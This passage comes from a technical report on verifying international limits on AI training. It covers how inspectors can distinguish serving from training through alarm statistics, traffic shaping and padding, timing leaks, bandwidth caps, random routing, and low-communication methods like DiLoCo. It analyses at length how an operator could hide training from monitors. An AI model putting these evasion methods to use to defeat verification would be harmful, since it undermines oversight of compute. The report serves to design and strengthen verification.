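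Wang calculated how far counting alarms over many page loads can make up for a poor detector. The example attack catches 90% of visits to the chosen page and wrongly flags 20% of other visits, which is roughly what the attack achieved against Tamaraw. Someone who loads 1,000 other pages sets off about 200 alarms, give or take 13, while someone whose 1,000 loads include 100 visits to the chosen page sets off about 270. The attacker can set a threshold that identifies 97% of people who made those 100 visits and wrongly accuses 0.1% of those who made none. With only 50 visits, the attacker identifies 67% and wrongly accuses 1%, and with ten visits the method hardly works. By the same reasoning, a run concentrated at one site is much easier to find than one that spreads the same number of hours over many sites.

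These figures depend on the errors being independent, and in a data centre they often won't be. A large backup or the launch of a new model can produce unusual traffic for half a day. If the 88 false alarms arrived as seven episodes of about 12 hours, each episode would break the four-in-a-day rule, and the inspector would have seven false alarms a year instead of one in 30 years. More generally, if every pair of windows has the same correlation *ρ*, then *n* windows are worth only

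*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 526 hours of the run count as about ten, and a longer record would add almost nothing.

Kimpson and colleagues' results show both the benefit and the limit. Their detector looks for the rhythm of training steps in a site's power use, and they tested it on simulated readings. A 1% error rate on five-minute windows would mean more than 1,000 false alarms a year. By judging a whole day at once, they lowered the rate to 0.1% per day-long run, or about one false alarm every three years. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step and hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but only 13% of the day-long runs. (In small-scale training, it also required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.)

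If those misses had been independent, a day's 288 windows would have contained about 78 alarms, compared with three at an honest site, and almost no run would have gone undetected. The misses probably clustered in certain runs, and false alarms can persist in the same way. Other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the detector, and power-management hardware can produce a steady oscillation. Averaging over a longer period only strengthens such false alarms.

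If an operator tests disguises privately and finds one that sets off no more alarms than honest serving does, checking more windows will not reveal it. An operator who knows the four-in-a-day rule could also train undisguised for only two hours a day. The 526-hour run would then take almost nine months, and a monthly count would expose it by showing about 67 alarms instead of seven. The inspector should therefore count over several periods and not announce every threshold. Adding a second kind of measurement would help more than recording for longer from the same tap, because a disguise that works on network traffic may not work on power use, and a harmless event that disturbs one measurement may not disturb the other.

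## Checking an interconnect that runs at a constant rate

During ordinary training, the links between pods alternate between quiet periods, when the pods compute, and heavy traffic, when they exchange data. An operator could remove this pattern with constant-rate shaping, so that an inspector who plotted the traffic over time would see a flat line.

### The price of a flat line

Suppose each training step consists of *C* seconds of computing followed by an exchange of *B* bytes, over a link that always sends *r* bytes a second. The exchange takes *B* / *r* seconds, so the whole step takes

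*C* + *B* / *r* seconds.

While the chips compute, the link sends *r* × *C* bytes of dummy data, and the bandwidth overhead is *r* × *C* / *B*.

Each of a reference pod's 256 outward fibres can carry 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, a pod sends about 400 gigabytes per step. If the operator spreads this over 20 fibres, each carries 20 gigabytes and, at full speed, finishes the exchange in 0.4 seconds. With 9.6 seconds of computing, the step takes ten seconds, the same as without shaping. While the pod computes, each fibre sends 480 gigabytes of dummy data, 24 times as much as the real data.

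A lower fixed rate needs less dummy data but makes the chips wait. The last column shows how long a run would take at each step time, assuming it has as many steps as would fit in Beam's 21.9 days at ten seconds per step.

| Fixed rate | Exchange | Whole step | Dummy data per step | Overhead | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s | 0.4 s | 10.0 s | 480 GB | 2,400% | 21.9 days |
| 10 GB/s | 2 s | 11.6 s | 96 GB | 480% | 25.4 days |
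| 5 GB/s | 4 s | 13.6 s | 48 GB | 240% | 29.8 days |
| 2 GB/s | 10 s | 19.6 s | 19.2 GB | 96% | 42.9 days |

The overhead is the computing time divided by the exchange time, so in this arrangement the operator can reduce it only by lengthening the exchange. At 2 gigabytes a second, the chips sit idle for just over half of every step. They draw less power while they wait, so the site's power use would rise and fall sharply with each step even though the network traffic stayed constant. The high rate is probably the better choice for the operator, because the fibres are already in place and idle chips cost far more than dummy data.

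### When computing and communication overlap

Most large training runs start exchanging gradients before the computing ends. The backward pass produces the gradients of the last layers first, and the chips can send those while they work on the earlier layers. If the exchange could overlap with all of the computing, a step would take only as long as the slower of the two. A link at 2.08 gigabytes a second would then move 20 gigabytes in 9.6 seconds. Traffic would be constant without dummy data, and the step would be slightly shorter than the original ten seconds.

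Ordinary training falls short of this ideal because the forward pass produces no new gradients. If the backward pass takes two thirds of the computing time, a common rule of thumb, the link has 6.4 seconds to move the 20 gigabytes and needs a rate of about 3.1 gigabytes a second. To keep that rate constant, it sends 10 gigabytes of dummy data during the forward pass, an overhead of 50%. The real overhead would be somewhat higher, because the last gradients are ready only when the backward pass ends. Jiang and colleagues mention DeepSpeed-ZeRO as one technique that overlaps communication with computing, but still found that each step ended with a period of data-parallel traffic.

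An inspector therefore shouldn't rely on the overhead of shaping to deter operators. If communication overlaps well with computation, an operator could keep a training run's traffic at a constant rate by adding a modest amount of dummy data, with almost no lost time.

### What stays visible

Shaping hides when the real data move, but the link must still carry all of them. The lowest rate that would not slow down a perfectly overlapped run is 2.08 gigabytes a second on each of 20 fibres, which means a pod still sends 333 gigabits a second to other pods. Each fibre is only 4% full at this rate, so the inspector should compare the traffic with the very little that serving pods need to exchange, not with the link's capacity.

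Low-communication training weakens this evidence. If the pods exchanged gradients once every 500 steps and spread each exchange evenly over the interval, this traffic would average about 0.67 gigabits a second per pod, slightly less than the traffic from the pod's answers to users. Only limiting total traffic, or accounting for all of it, could rule out a stream that small.

Shaping also doesn't hide which machines exchange data. LLMPrism, the monitoring system described earlier, needs gaps between transfers to find the training steps, and a constant-rate stream has none. But it groups machines into jobs using only which ones exchange data and which servers they sit in. If 72 pods pass gradients around a ring, each sends a heavy stream to the same neighbour for weeks, even if the rate is constant.

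To hide the ring, the operator would have to send equal streams between all the pods, including those that are serving. Each pod would need 399 streams of 333 gigabits a second, or 133 terabits a second in total, but its outward fibres can carry only 102.4. The operator could instead have each of the 72 pods exchange smaller pieces directly with the other 71. Sending matching dummy streams to the remaining 328 pods would add dummy traffic equal to 4.6 times the real data. That would fit on the fibres, but the operator would still have to explain the traffic.

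Encryption can hide which pods communicate with each other, and it adds less overhead. If the operator encrypts each link separately, addresses included, a tap between a pod and a central switch records a steady stream but doesn't reveal which pod it is going to. The inspector then needs the keys or a tap where the addresses are readable.

### Leaks in the timing

A stream designed to be constant may still vary when it is sent. Fu, Graham and colleagues (2003), in *On Effectiveness of Link Padding for Statistical Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested a padded link between two Linux computers. Every 10 milliseconds the sender released one packet, a real one if any was waiting and a dummy otherwise. All packets were encrypted and the same size. Real packets arrived at an average of either 10 or 40 a second, and an observer had to say which, so a random guess would be right half the time.

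The variance of the gaps between packets revealed the real traffic, as did their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread, but the average gap did not. The observer's success rate with either measure approached 100% as more gaps were collected. The irregularity came from the sending computer, where each arriving real packet interrupted the processor and could slightly delay the timer. More real traffic therefore made the supposedly constant gaps more irregular.

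Fu, Graham and colleagues worked out how fast such a leak adds up in *Analytical and Empirical Analysis of Countermeasures to Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2003). When the two levels of real traffic produce nearly the same variance, their formula for entropy simplifies to a success rate of about

1 − 4 / (*n* × *d*²),

where *n* is the number of gaps observed and *d* the relative difference in variance. The rate never falls below 50%. If real traffic raises the variance by 1%, the observer needs about four million gaps to be right 99% of the time. The link in the experiment would take 11 hours to produce them. A 400-gigabit link sending 1,500-byte packets produces 33 million gaps a second and would take about an eighth of a second.

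In the example above, each exchange at full speed lasts 0.4 seconds and contains about 13 million gaps. Even if the exchange changed the variance by only 0.01%, the inspector could collect the 40 billion gaps needed from 3,000 exchanges, or a little over eight hours of training. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the gaps are independent, that the tap's clock is precise enough and that the inspector can line up the steps correctly. But it shows why a small flaw in the shaping matters more over a month of training than over one page load.

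The tap's location also matters. With 1,000 packets, the observer in the second study was right almost every time when listening beside the sender, but about 70% of the time when other traffic kept a shared link 40% busy. Across 15 routers between Ohio and Texas, the success rate was still above 65% during the quiet night hours. An inspector's tap would normally sit close to the sender, where the signal is clearest.

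Fu and colleagues proposed varying the gaps between packets at random, so that larger, deliberate variations hide the small delays. With a random spread of 1 millisecond, the observer would need more than 100 billion packets, or about 32 years of listening to their link, to be right 99% of the time. A 400-gigabit link sends that many packets in under an hour, but its delays and random gaps would be on a different scale, so these figures don't show how well the remedy would work there. Graham, Zhu and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Using covert channels to evaluate the effectiveness of flow confidentiality measures* that padding can hide traffic perfectly in principle but is very difficult to implement correctly.

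### Padding at the speed of a switch

Specialised hardware avoids much of this problem. The *ditto* system (Meier, Lenders and Vanbever, 2022) builds padding into programmable network switches, which handle packets without an ordinary operating system. It sends packets in a repeating pattern of sizes, such as 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500 bytes. Each position in the pattern has two queues, one for real packets and one that always holds dummies. If a real packet is waiting, the switch pads it to the right size and sends it. Otherwise, it sends a dummy.

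On a 100-gigabit link, the switches carried up to 60 gigabits a second of recorded internet traffic with almost no loss. When all the packets were the same size, they reached 90. Large gradient exchanges consist mostly of full-size packets, so they would probably be closer to 90. The extra hardware is a bigger drawback. The prototype uses up extra switch ports, and Meier and colleagues estimate that a 64-port switch could protect around 20 links. At that ratio, a reference pod would need about 51 such switches to protect all its outward fibres. Each fibre is four times as fast as the 100-gigabit link, though newer switches might do better.

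The gaps between packets looked the same at every level of real traffic from 0 to 100 gigabits a second. An observer with a clock accurate to 3.2 nanoseconds could not have told 92 to 97% of them apart. A neural network trained to recognise websites did no better than chance, but it used only packet direction, and the researchers ran it on a link slowed to 500 megabits a second to record the traffic. Neither result rules out a tiny difference that would show up over billions of gaps, so an inspector should run Fu's tests on any such switch before accepting that its output carries no information.

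Observers can also look behind the padding more directly, by sending probe traffic into the network and using it to work out what the hidden traffic is doing. *Active traffic analysis attacks and countermeasures* (2003), by Fu's team, describes this attack. Meier and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in ditto. Someone with machines at both ends of a padded link can send packets through it and estimate the other real traffic from their delays and losses, because real packets replace dummies but have to share the link with each other.

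An inspector could openly ask to send test data over the interconnect and measure its delays. On the fibre that runs at 50 gigabytes a second, the test data would pass freely for 9.6 seconds, then be delayed by the gradients for 0.4 seconds before passing freely again, so the delays would reveal the hidden cycle. The operator could defeat the test by reserving capacity for the inspector's packets, so the inspector would need to examine the switch's settings or make the test data indistinguishable from the operator's own.

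### Cheaper shaping for cloud services

Cloud researchers have mostly tried to avoid sending at a constant rate because it wastes a lot of bandwidth when demand comes in bursts. In a study of anonymity networks, Shmatikov and Wang found that constant-rate cover traffic needed prohibitively long delays to protect realistic traffic with a reasonable amount of padding.

*Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2019) protects a cloud server from other customers who share its network. It sends dummy data only in response to requests. It sorts the possible replies into groups and gives every reply in a group the same schedule of packets, so an observer learns the group but not the reply. The shaping runs outside the customer's virtual machine and masks its own processing delays, which prevents the kind of leak that Fu's team found.

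The average padding overhead was fourfold for a video service with 1,218 videos in 19 groups, and 142.8% for a medical website. On the medical site, peak throughput fell by 14.4% and replies took 10 to 18 times as long as without protection. A classifier that identified unprotected videos with over 99% accuracy did no better than chance at telling apart four protected videos from the same group.

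Sabzi, Vora and colleagues (2023), in *NetShaper*, let the traffic follow demand more closely and add random noise. At regular intervals, their software measures how much data is waiting, adds a random amount to that figure and sends the total, using dummy data where necessary. If the random amount is negative, some real data has to wait. The method gives differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn. The limit applies to streams that differ by no more than a chosen amount, Δ, within a time window. The standard deviation of the noise is

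Δ × √(2 × ln(1.25 / *δ*)) / *ε*,

where *ε* limits how strongly one interval can favour one stream over another and *δ* is the chance that this limit fails.

Sabzi and colleagues report that small amounts of noise defeat current attacks on video and web traffic. Hiding a gradient exchange would take far more noise. To make a step with a 20-gigabyte exchange resemble a step without one, Δ has to be at least 20 gigabytes. With *ε* = 1 and *δ* at one in a million, the noise would have a standard deviation of 106 gigabytes in every interval, about five times the data it is meant to hide.

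The guarantee also weakens with time, roughly in proportion to the square root of the length of the stream. A Beam-length run contains about 189,000 ten-second steps, so a limit that held for one step would be about 435 times looser over the whole run. The protection from true constant-rate traffic doesn't weaken with time, so it is the more serious obstacle for an inspector, despite its higher overhead.

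### When the operator cites spies

An operator may have an honest reason to run an interconnect at a constant rate. Meier and colleagues point out that governments have tapped intercontinental fibres, that nobody can guard a long cable along its whole length, and that Amazon, Microsoft and the French cloud company OVH already encrypt such links because of this risk. Traffic patterns can also reveal commercial secrets. Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, showed that the changing load on a chip's memory connection reveals where one layer of an image-recognition model ends and the next begins, which helps an attacker rebuild the model. When they shaped that connection to a constant rate, with an average performance overhead of 14.6%, their attack produced too many false positives to be useful. The chip was serving a finished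 model, so padding alone does not indicate training.

The inspector should first ask who might be spying and where they could listen. ditto protects cables between sites and assumes that nobody can tap the network inside them. Banerjee and colleagues' attacker is another customer on the same chip, or the cloud company itself. These are good reasons to pad a cable that leaves the building or a chip that strangers share, but much weaker reasons to pad the links between pods in a guarded hall where one company controls every machine. If the operator is worried about the inspector's own tap, it can use the arrangement described earlier, in which it receives a copy of everything the tap sends out.

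An operator can use padding to protect its users and the design of its model without hiding from an inspector whether the pods are serving or training. Similarly, Pacer and NetShaper hide which video or page a user receives but explicitly do not aim to hide the kind of service.

The operator should also have to justify the rate, because constant-rate shaping hides real traffic at any rate high enough to carry it. If serving pods exchange only control messages and small files, a steady 1 gigabit a second per pod would hide those as well as 20 fibres running at full speed. At 1 gigabit a second, a 400-gigabyte gradient exchange would take 53 minutes. An operator that insists on the higher rate should be able to name the serving traffic that needs it. It should also explain why the padding covers some pods and not others, and say whether the padding was in use before the agreement or at sites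 nobody inspects.

Two technical arrangements would let an honest operator keep the protection that padding provides. One is to put the inspector's tap on the inner side of the equipment that adds the padding, so that the tap records the real traffic while a spy on the outer cable still sees a constant stream. Because the tap's record of sizes and times could reveal secrets, it should go to a secure checking facility like the one nacicankaya proposes, where the inspector supplies the hashes and the operator supplies the original data.

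The other is to make the dummy data reproducible. The operator would generate it from a secret starting number and later enter that number, with any encryption keys, into the same facility. The facility could then recreate any sampled piece of dummy data, and gradient data passed off as padding would not match the recreated version. In the example at 50 gigabytes a second, real data makes up 4% of the stream, but the chance that 100 randomly timed samples would all miss it is 0.96 to the power of 100, or 1.7%. With a slower rate or good overlap, the real share is larger and a handful of samples would be enough.

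If the operator refuses both arrangements, the inspector can't tell padding from gradients and should count every byte on the constant-rate links as real traffic between pods.

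## Capping and counting total traffic

The data that a training run needs still has to cross the link, however an operator pads or shapes the traffic. Observers could often identify web pages from total bytes and duration despite padding. An inspector can count a pod's traffic over an hour or a month and compare the total with what serving needs. The inspector can also install a bandwidth cap to stop the pod from sending or receiving more than an agreed amount.

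Padding doesn't help against a cap, because dummy data counts towards it and leaves less room for gradients. The inspector doesn't have to recognise training in the traffic. Mistakes are also less serious, since a cap that is too low slows an honest service but doesn't lead to a false accusation.

At the reference site, a pod serving at full rate sends about 182 terabytes in 21.9 days, the length of the Beam run. One gradient exchange for the 100-billion-parameter model takes 400 gigabytes, so a pod that answered no users could make about 450 exchanges with the same traffic. An ordinary run of that length needs 189,000 exchanges, but one that synchronises every 500 steps needs only 378. A cap at the normal serving rate would therefore stop ordinary training but might not stop low-communication training.

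### From fixed sets to bandwidth caps

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed "fixed sets", small groups of chips that have fast links within the group but would be hard to connect to chips outside it. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, has since listed fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the possible ways to enforce conditions on exported chips.

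A fixed set has to be built at the factory, but Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea so that it works for chips already in use. They change the network equipment around each group of chips instead. Inspectors would check this equipment with cameras and random visits, without seeing the operator's code, models or data.

They based the limit on the training run they wanted to prevent. In ordinary training, each 128-chip pod working on Llama 3.1 405B would exchange 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds. They assumed that low-communication methods could make each exchange 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which leaves 8.12 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13.1 megabytes a second. Slowing even that run 100-fold requires a cap of about 131 kilobytes a second. Serving needs 85 kilobytes a second, so they suggested a cap of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit) in each direction and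 called the figure illustrative.

They also checked whether an operator could avoid exchanging gradients by giving each of 128 pods different layers of one model. Even if the model passed unusually small activations between pods, the cap would let through only 12.5 tokens a second. With activations compressed 100-fold, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

A cap this low also obstructs legitimate work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that allows full speed for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could exchange gradients during those periods, but if each training step takes ten seconds, the pods would have to train separately for about 17,000 steps between exchanges. The inspector could prevent this too by allowing full speed only into the pod, since loading a model doesn't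 require a fast outbound link.

The cap also has to cover every route data can take, including wireless ones. Scher and Thiergart note that about 500 megabits a second, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals.

### An experiment on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built and tested a simple version of such a limit for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, published in July 2026. They used a 100-gigabit Ethernet link to join two servers, each with two A100 chips, one generation older than the H100. A program on each server recorded the network counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly looked at five-minute averages.

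They continued training two existing language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture of experts. They ran a text model, an image generator and a video generator to represent honest serving. They then repeated the Llama training with DiLoCo, the low-communication method, with the servers combining their results only once every 500 steps.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s throughout |
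| DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps | None, then spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Image generation, one image every two seconds | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Text answers | About 10 kB/s |

Video generation needed less bandwidth than image generation because the chips spent longer computing between transfers. DiLoCo cut the Llama run's total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the monitor still flagged the run.

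Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose two alarm thresholds for this set-up, a rate of 1 megabyte a second and a total of 2 gigabytes in an hour. The hourly total matters because an operator could time short bursts to fall between the 15-second readings. They also suggest a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second. Ordinary training used at least 2 gigabytes a second, so the cap would slow it about 2,000-fold.

DiLoCo would have broken the limits even without visible spikes. At two bytes per value, the changes to an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes, eight times the hourly allowance. If the operator spread each exchange evenly over 500 ten-second steps, the traffic would average 3.2 megabytes a second. Compressing each value to four bits would reduce this to 0.8 megabytes a second, just under the rate limit, but the total would still be 2.9 gigabytes an hour, above the 2-gigabyte allowance.

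The limits are this tight partly because each server has only two chips. One megabyte a second for two chips is half a megabyte a second per chip. The same allowance per chip would let a 256-chip reference pod send 128 megabytes a second, more than it sends when serving at full rate. The size of a gradient exchange depends on the model, not the number of chips, so a cap that grows with the number of chips lets larger pods finish each exchange faster. An inspector should therefore keep pods as small as efficient serving allows.

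Legitimate serving could break the limits too. An image service running at 700 kilobytes a second for an hour would send 2.5 gigabytes. Loading a model also exceeded the rate limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or first checking the model on a server that the inspector trusts. For other sites they propose a default of 1 to 10 megabits a second between servers, but the 72-chip serving unit in their own example needs 11.5.

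The researchers acknowledge the experiment's weaknesses. The monitor is software on the operator's own machines, so an average developer could falsify its readings. It covers only the main network card and the connections inside each server, not other cards or the management network. The experiment served each model on one or two chips, while production services use dozens. The links inside each server were about 20 times slower than in a good training cluster. The tests left out research experiments, which use a significant share of AI chips, and non-AI work such as weather simulation. The researchers chose the thresholds largely by looking at graphs of their own results.

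They also list weaknesses of the method. A cap does not reveal which model a pod is serving, and it does not restrict training that stays inside the pod. It may also fail against reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of generating answers, and against LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's parameters. The experiment therefore supports the basic contrast between training and serving traffic, but provides little evidence about whether the method would work against a state that is trying to cheat.

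### Random routing between pods

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* supplements the cap with another obstacle to training. The operator divides the site into pods just large enough to serve the largest permitted model. In the paper's example, that model has 6 trillion parameters and a pod is one Nvidia NVL72 rack with 72 GB200 chips. Each pod may send and receive up to 1 gigabit a second, averaged over a minute. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, and pods cannot contact each other directly.

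Random routing is meant to disrupt pipeline training across pods, in which each pod must send its results to a pod that holds the next layers. Most results instead go to pods that can't use them, and they also use up the receiving pods' allowances.

The design calculates how many times slower training becomes. It assumes that the operator wants to train a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size of the permitted one. The slowdown is at least

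*τ* × 2 × (*S* − 1) × *b* / (*f* × *β*).

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* | Tokens a second on which one pod could train without a cap | 12,000 |
| *S* | Pods needed to hold one copy of the model during training | 16 |
| 2 × (*S* − 1) | Transfers between pods for each token, 15 forward and 15 back | 30 |
| *b* | Bytes in each transfer | 32,768 |
| *f* | Share of pods that can use a given transfer | About 1/16 |
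| *β* | Cap in bytes a second | 125 million |

Memory determines *S*. At 8 bytes per parameter, including the values that the training method needs, the model takes up 480 terabytes. A pod has 30.5 terabytes of memory, so the model needs 16 pods. If the operator spreads copies evenly over the site, about one pod in 16 holds any given part, which gives *f*.

Without a cap, each pod would have to handle 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 bytes, or about 11.8 gigabytes, a second, which is 94 times the cap. Because only about one delivery in 16 reaches a pod that can use it, the slowdown rises to about 1,500-fold. Compressing the transfers to a quarter of their size would reduce the slowdown to about 370-fold. Even then, a large run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would occupy 10,000 pods, or 720,000 chips, for about four years. Without the restrictions, 440 pods could finish it in three months.

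Much of that protection depends on who assigns pods to routers. If the operator could put all the pods holding one part of the model behind the same router, random routing would no longer add to the slowdown, which would drop to about 90-fold, or 25-fold with compression. Lucid Computing therefore recommends that the inspector control the assignment and reshuffle it regularly. After each reshuffle, the operator would need 30 to 70 hours to move the model's data back into place through the capped links.

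The slowdown also depends on the size of the forbidden model. If that model is twice the size of the permitted one, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 300-fold, or 75-fold with compression, assuming the computing per token shrinks in proportion and the transfers stay the same size. Raising the cap from one gigabit a second to ten would divide every slowdown by ten.

Operators would have to change how they run their services. A model that searches the web or runs code would have to ask a program outside the pod to do it, then receive the result as a new request. Random routing also prevents a service from keeping a conversation on the pod that already holds its cached context. Lucid says the effect on performance needs more research.

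When Lucid published the design, nobody had built it or tested it against attacks. An AI model, Claude, produced the appendix with the formula and estimates. The arithmetic in the example is easy to reproduce, but independent specialists should check the assumptions, especially since Lucid works in AI verification and has an interest in the result.

Lucid makes no claim about models that fit in one pod during training. By its figures, a pod's 30.5 terabytes could hold a model of about 3.8 trillion parameters. The limit would be about 840 billion parameters at the more usual 16 bytes per parameter and using only the chips' fastest memory.

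Marin, an open project, is training a model within that range. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and the plan is to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months (Hall, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). The run uses 11 NVL72 racks, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (*斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*, 2026). One rack would need almost three years for the same work. To train such a model in a few months, an operator would have to combine several pods, which low-communication training could make possible despite the cap.

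### How low-communication training works

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the basic method. Several groups of chips start with identical copies of a model, and each trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps. Each group then subtracts the old parameters from its new ones. The groups average these differences, called pseudogradients, and use the average to update the shared model. Then they start again from the updated copy.

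With 500 local steps per round, the groups synchronise about 500 times less often than in ordinary data-parallel training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them may produce a worse update than frequent synchronisation would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* treats this as a central limitation, though it also cites research in which DiLoCo matched or beat ordinary training with the same amount of computing.

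Evidence for long intervals comes mostly from small models. The 500-step result that Scher and Thiergart cite came from a model with 150 million parameters. In a later test with 1.1 billion parameters, DiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 local steps, and worse still with 500. Scher and Thiergart also cite a method that compressed gradients 117-fold without harming results, but only when it was used to train an existing model further. Their assumption that an operator could combine 100-fold savings from both techniques is therefore a cautious guess about the future, and nobody had shown it for a large model.

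Newer versions reduce both the size of exchanges and the time chips spend waiting for them. According to Lucid Computing, Streaming DiLoCo spreads the exchange over the time chips spend computing and sends only four bits per value. INTELLECT-1, a run with about 10 billion parameters, used eight bits per value and reportedly cut data-parallel traffic by a factor of about 400. Communication was no longer a serious bottleneck at that size, since the run's chips achieved 36 to 41% of their theoretical speed, close to the 38 to 43% in Llama 3's conventional run.

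*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) drops the requirement that all copies agree exactly after each round. The groups mix their parameters only approximately, and part of the mixing happens while the chips compute. In its experiments, training results were comparable to DiLoCo's or closely matched them, with less waiting and better tolerance of failed connections. An inspector therefore can't rely on seeing every pod synchronise at the same moment, though a meter would still count whatever data the pods exchanged. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) cites at least six related methods, including one that needs no exchange among all the groups.

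The largest public runs of this kind that Lucid's appendix cites trained models with about 10 billion parameters. The appendix relies on the INTELLECT-1 report from December 2024, so there may well be larger runs by now. Marin's model is more than 50 times as large, but it trains on ordinary fast links, so it is not evidence that DiLoCo works at that scale.

If it did, Lucid's cap would do little to stop it. Suppose 11 of Lucid's pods trained a model of Marin's size, sending their updates to an outside server that averaged them and returned the result. At two bytes per value, each pod would send and receive 1.07 terabytes per round, which takes 2.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second. If the pods did 500 ten-second steps per round, they would compute for 83 minutes, so training would be about 1.7 times slower. At four bits per value, the exchange would take 36 minutes and could happen entirely while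 the pods computed. Random routing would add little protection, because every pod would hold the whole model and could use any update that reached it. Lucid's claim that the router and cap prevent efficient training across pods even for these smaller models therefore looks too strong.

That may not matter if the agreement bans only much larger runs. Marin's run needs about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 370 times fewer than Lucid's example of a large run.

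Bandwidth can also create a loophole when an agreement uses it to define which chips inspectors monitor. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* quotes a draft that requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have more than 25 gigabits a second between machines or are networked to work together. An operator could scatter small groups of chips and train over links below the 25-gigabit threshold, which is about 32 times what a reference pod sends when serving. Inspectors would then have to show that the groups were working together.

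### How much traffic to allow per chip

Estimates of the bandwidth serving needs differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Scher and Thiergart's cap works out to about 0.008 megabits a second per chip. The token calculation in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* gives 0.16, and nacicankaya's traffic estimate, which was meant for designing network taps rather than setting a cap, gives 3. Lucid Computing allows 14.

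Part of the difference comes from the serving speeds compared earlier. Scher and Thiergart used about 310 tokens a second per chip, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin used 10,000, both at about two bytes per token. nacicankaya assumed about 1,500 output tokens a second per chip, but at 250 bytes per token, including the wrapping.

Lucid's allowance is so high mainly because of images. It estimates that text prompts need at most 6 megabytes a second per pod, or about 0.7 megabits a second per chip. Prompts with many images could need up to 60 megabytes a second per pod, and Lucid then roughly doubles that figure to leave room for error.

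The table applies each allowance to a reference pod that takes part in training the 100-billion-parameter model. The assumptions are that each exchange transfers 400 gigabytes at two bytes per value, a step takes ten seconds, and the exchange can run while the chips compute. The last column uses four bits per value instead. If a server outside the pods did the averaging, the exchange times would halve.

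| Allowance per chip | Per pod | Time for one exchange | Ordinary training | Synchronising every 500 steps | Same, four bits per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 Mb/s | 2 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 160,000 times slower | 320 times slower | 80 times slower |
| 0.16 Mb/s | 41 Mb/s | 22 hours | 7,800 times slower | 16 times slower | 4 times slower |
| 3 Mb/s | 0.77 Gb/s | 69 minutes | 420 times slower | No delay | No delay |
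| 14 Mb/s | 3.6 Gb/s | 15 minutes | 90 times slower | No delay | No delay |

Every allowance makes ordinary training impractical, but only the two lower ones would slow a low-communication run that synchronised every 500 steps. If the model needed an exchange every 125 steps to train well, the 3-megabit allowance would slow the run by a factor of about 3.3 at two bytes per value, and the 14-megabit allowance still would not slow it. If an agreement adopted a cap "sufficient for serving" without saying how to calculate it, the resulting cap could therefore do nothing against the agreement's main threat.

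The inspector can lower the cap without slowing text services much, for example by having the pod send bare tokens and letting a gateway outside the capped link add the wrapping. At four bytes per token, a reference pod's answers then take 1.5 megabytes a second instead of 96. Services that handle images could run on separate pods with a higher cap and closer checks. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar division and mention that a service could accept images but return only text.

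Separate limits for each direction would help too, because serving traffic is often lopsided, while a training pod has to send about as much as it receives. Lucid allows 125 megabytes a second in each direction, although it estimates that a text service sends out only 1 to 2 megabytes a second. Services that return embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent a text) send about 10. Most pods could therefore have a much lower outbound cap and still accept prompts with images.

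An outbound cap of 3 megabytes a second would allow the reference pod twice the traffic it needs to send bare-token answers at full load. Under this cap, one 400-gigabyte exchange would take about 37 hours. If the pods synchronised every 500 steps, training would be about 27 times slower, and a run of Beam's length would take about 19 months. With four bits per value, training would be about 6.7 times slower and the run would take about 21 weeks. The exchange would fill the outbound link throughout, so the pods could not answer users without slowing the training further.

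## Reinforcement learning and other work that mixes serving with training

Bandwidth caps work because copies of a model in ordinary training have to exchange gradients. Some training needs very little of this exchange, so an operator could run it on serving pods with almost no disguise. The main example is reinforcement learning, where most of the computing time goes to generating answers. Generating training data for another model and training adapters (small add-ons to a model) raise the same problem.

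### Training that is mostly answer-writing

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It generates several answers to each problem, and a program scores them, for example by checking a mathematical result or running tests on code. An update then makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model generates the next batch. Generating answers, which researchers call the rollout, is technically the same as serving, so the machines that do it have no gradients to exchange.

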